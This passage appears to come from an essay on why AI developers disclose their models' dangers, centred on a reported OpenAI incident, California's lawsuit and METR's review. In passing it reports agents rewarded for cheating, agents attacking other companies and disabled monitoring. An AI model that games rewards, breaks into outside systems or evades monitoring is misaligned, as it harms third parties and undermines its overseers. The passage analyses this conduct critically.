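An AI company can benefit commercially from publishing the dangers of its own models. A model that might break into other companies must be very capable, and a developer that announces the problem looks more responsible than its rivals. The developer may also hope for regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and added that other companies' models would soon be just as capable. California's lawyers call the company's statements self-serving. They argue that talk of "rogue" AI evokes science fiction, when the attack followed from OpenAI's own decisions.

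As Richard Pipes said in defence of Team B, a motive can't make a factual claim false. It is more useful to ask how much a disclosure hurt the company and who decided what to leave out. OpenAI made itself look bad by admitting that one training run had rewarded agents for cheating, and that it had missed its own agents' attack for a week. But OpenAI also chose which week METR could examine, and Forlini notes that it did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

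The reports about OpenAI's economists are also evidence against the idea that companies welcome any publicity about dangerous AI. A forecast of mass unemployment implies a very powerful product too, yet staff described a reluctance to publish such work. Companies may prefer to publicise dangers they can offer to manage, such as hacking, and say less about harms that customers and voters would blame them for. This is only a guess, because few cases are known.

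Disclosing adverse findings has started to carry legal risk. In the case against OpenAI, Bonta cited the company's disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research report on how capable models become harder to supervise, according to Associated Press. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so publishing less may not protect them either.

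METR has proposed that companies log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A log kept from the start would make it harder to leave out embarrassing cases. Investigators with broader access could also interview the staff who were on call on 27 June.
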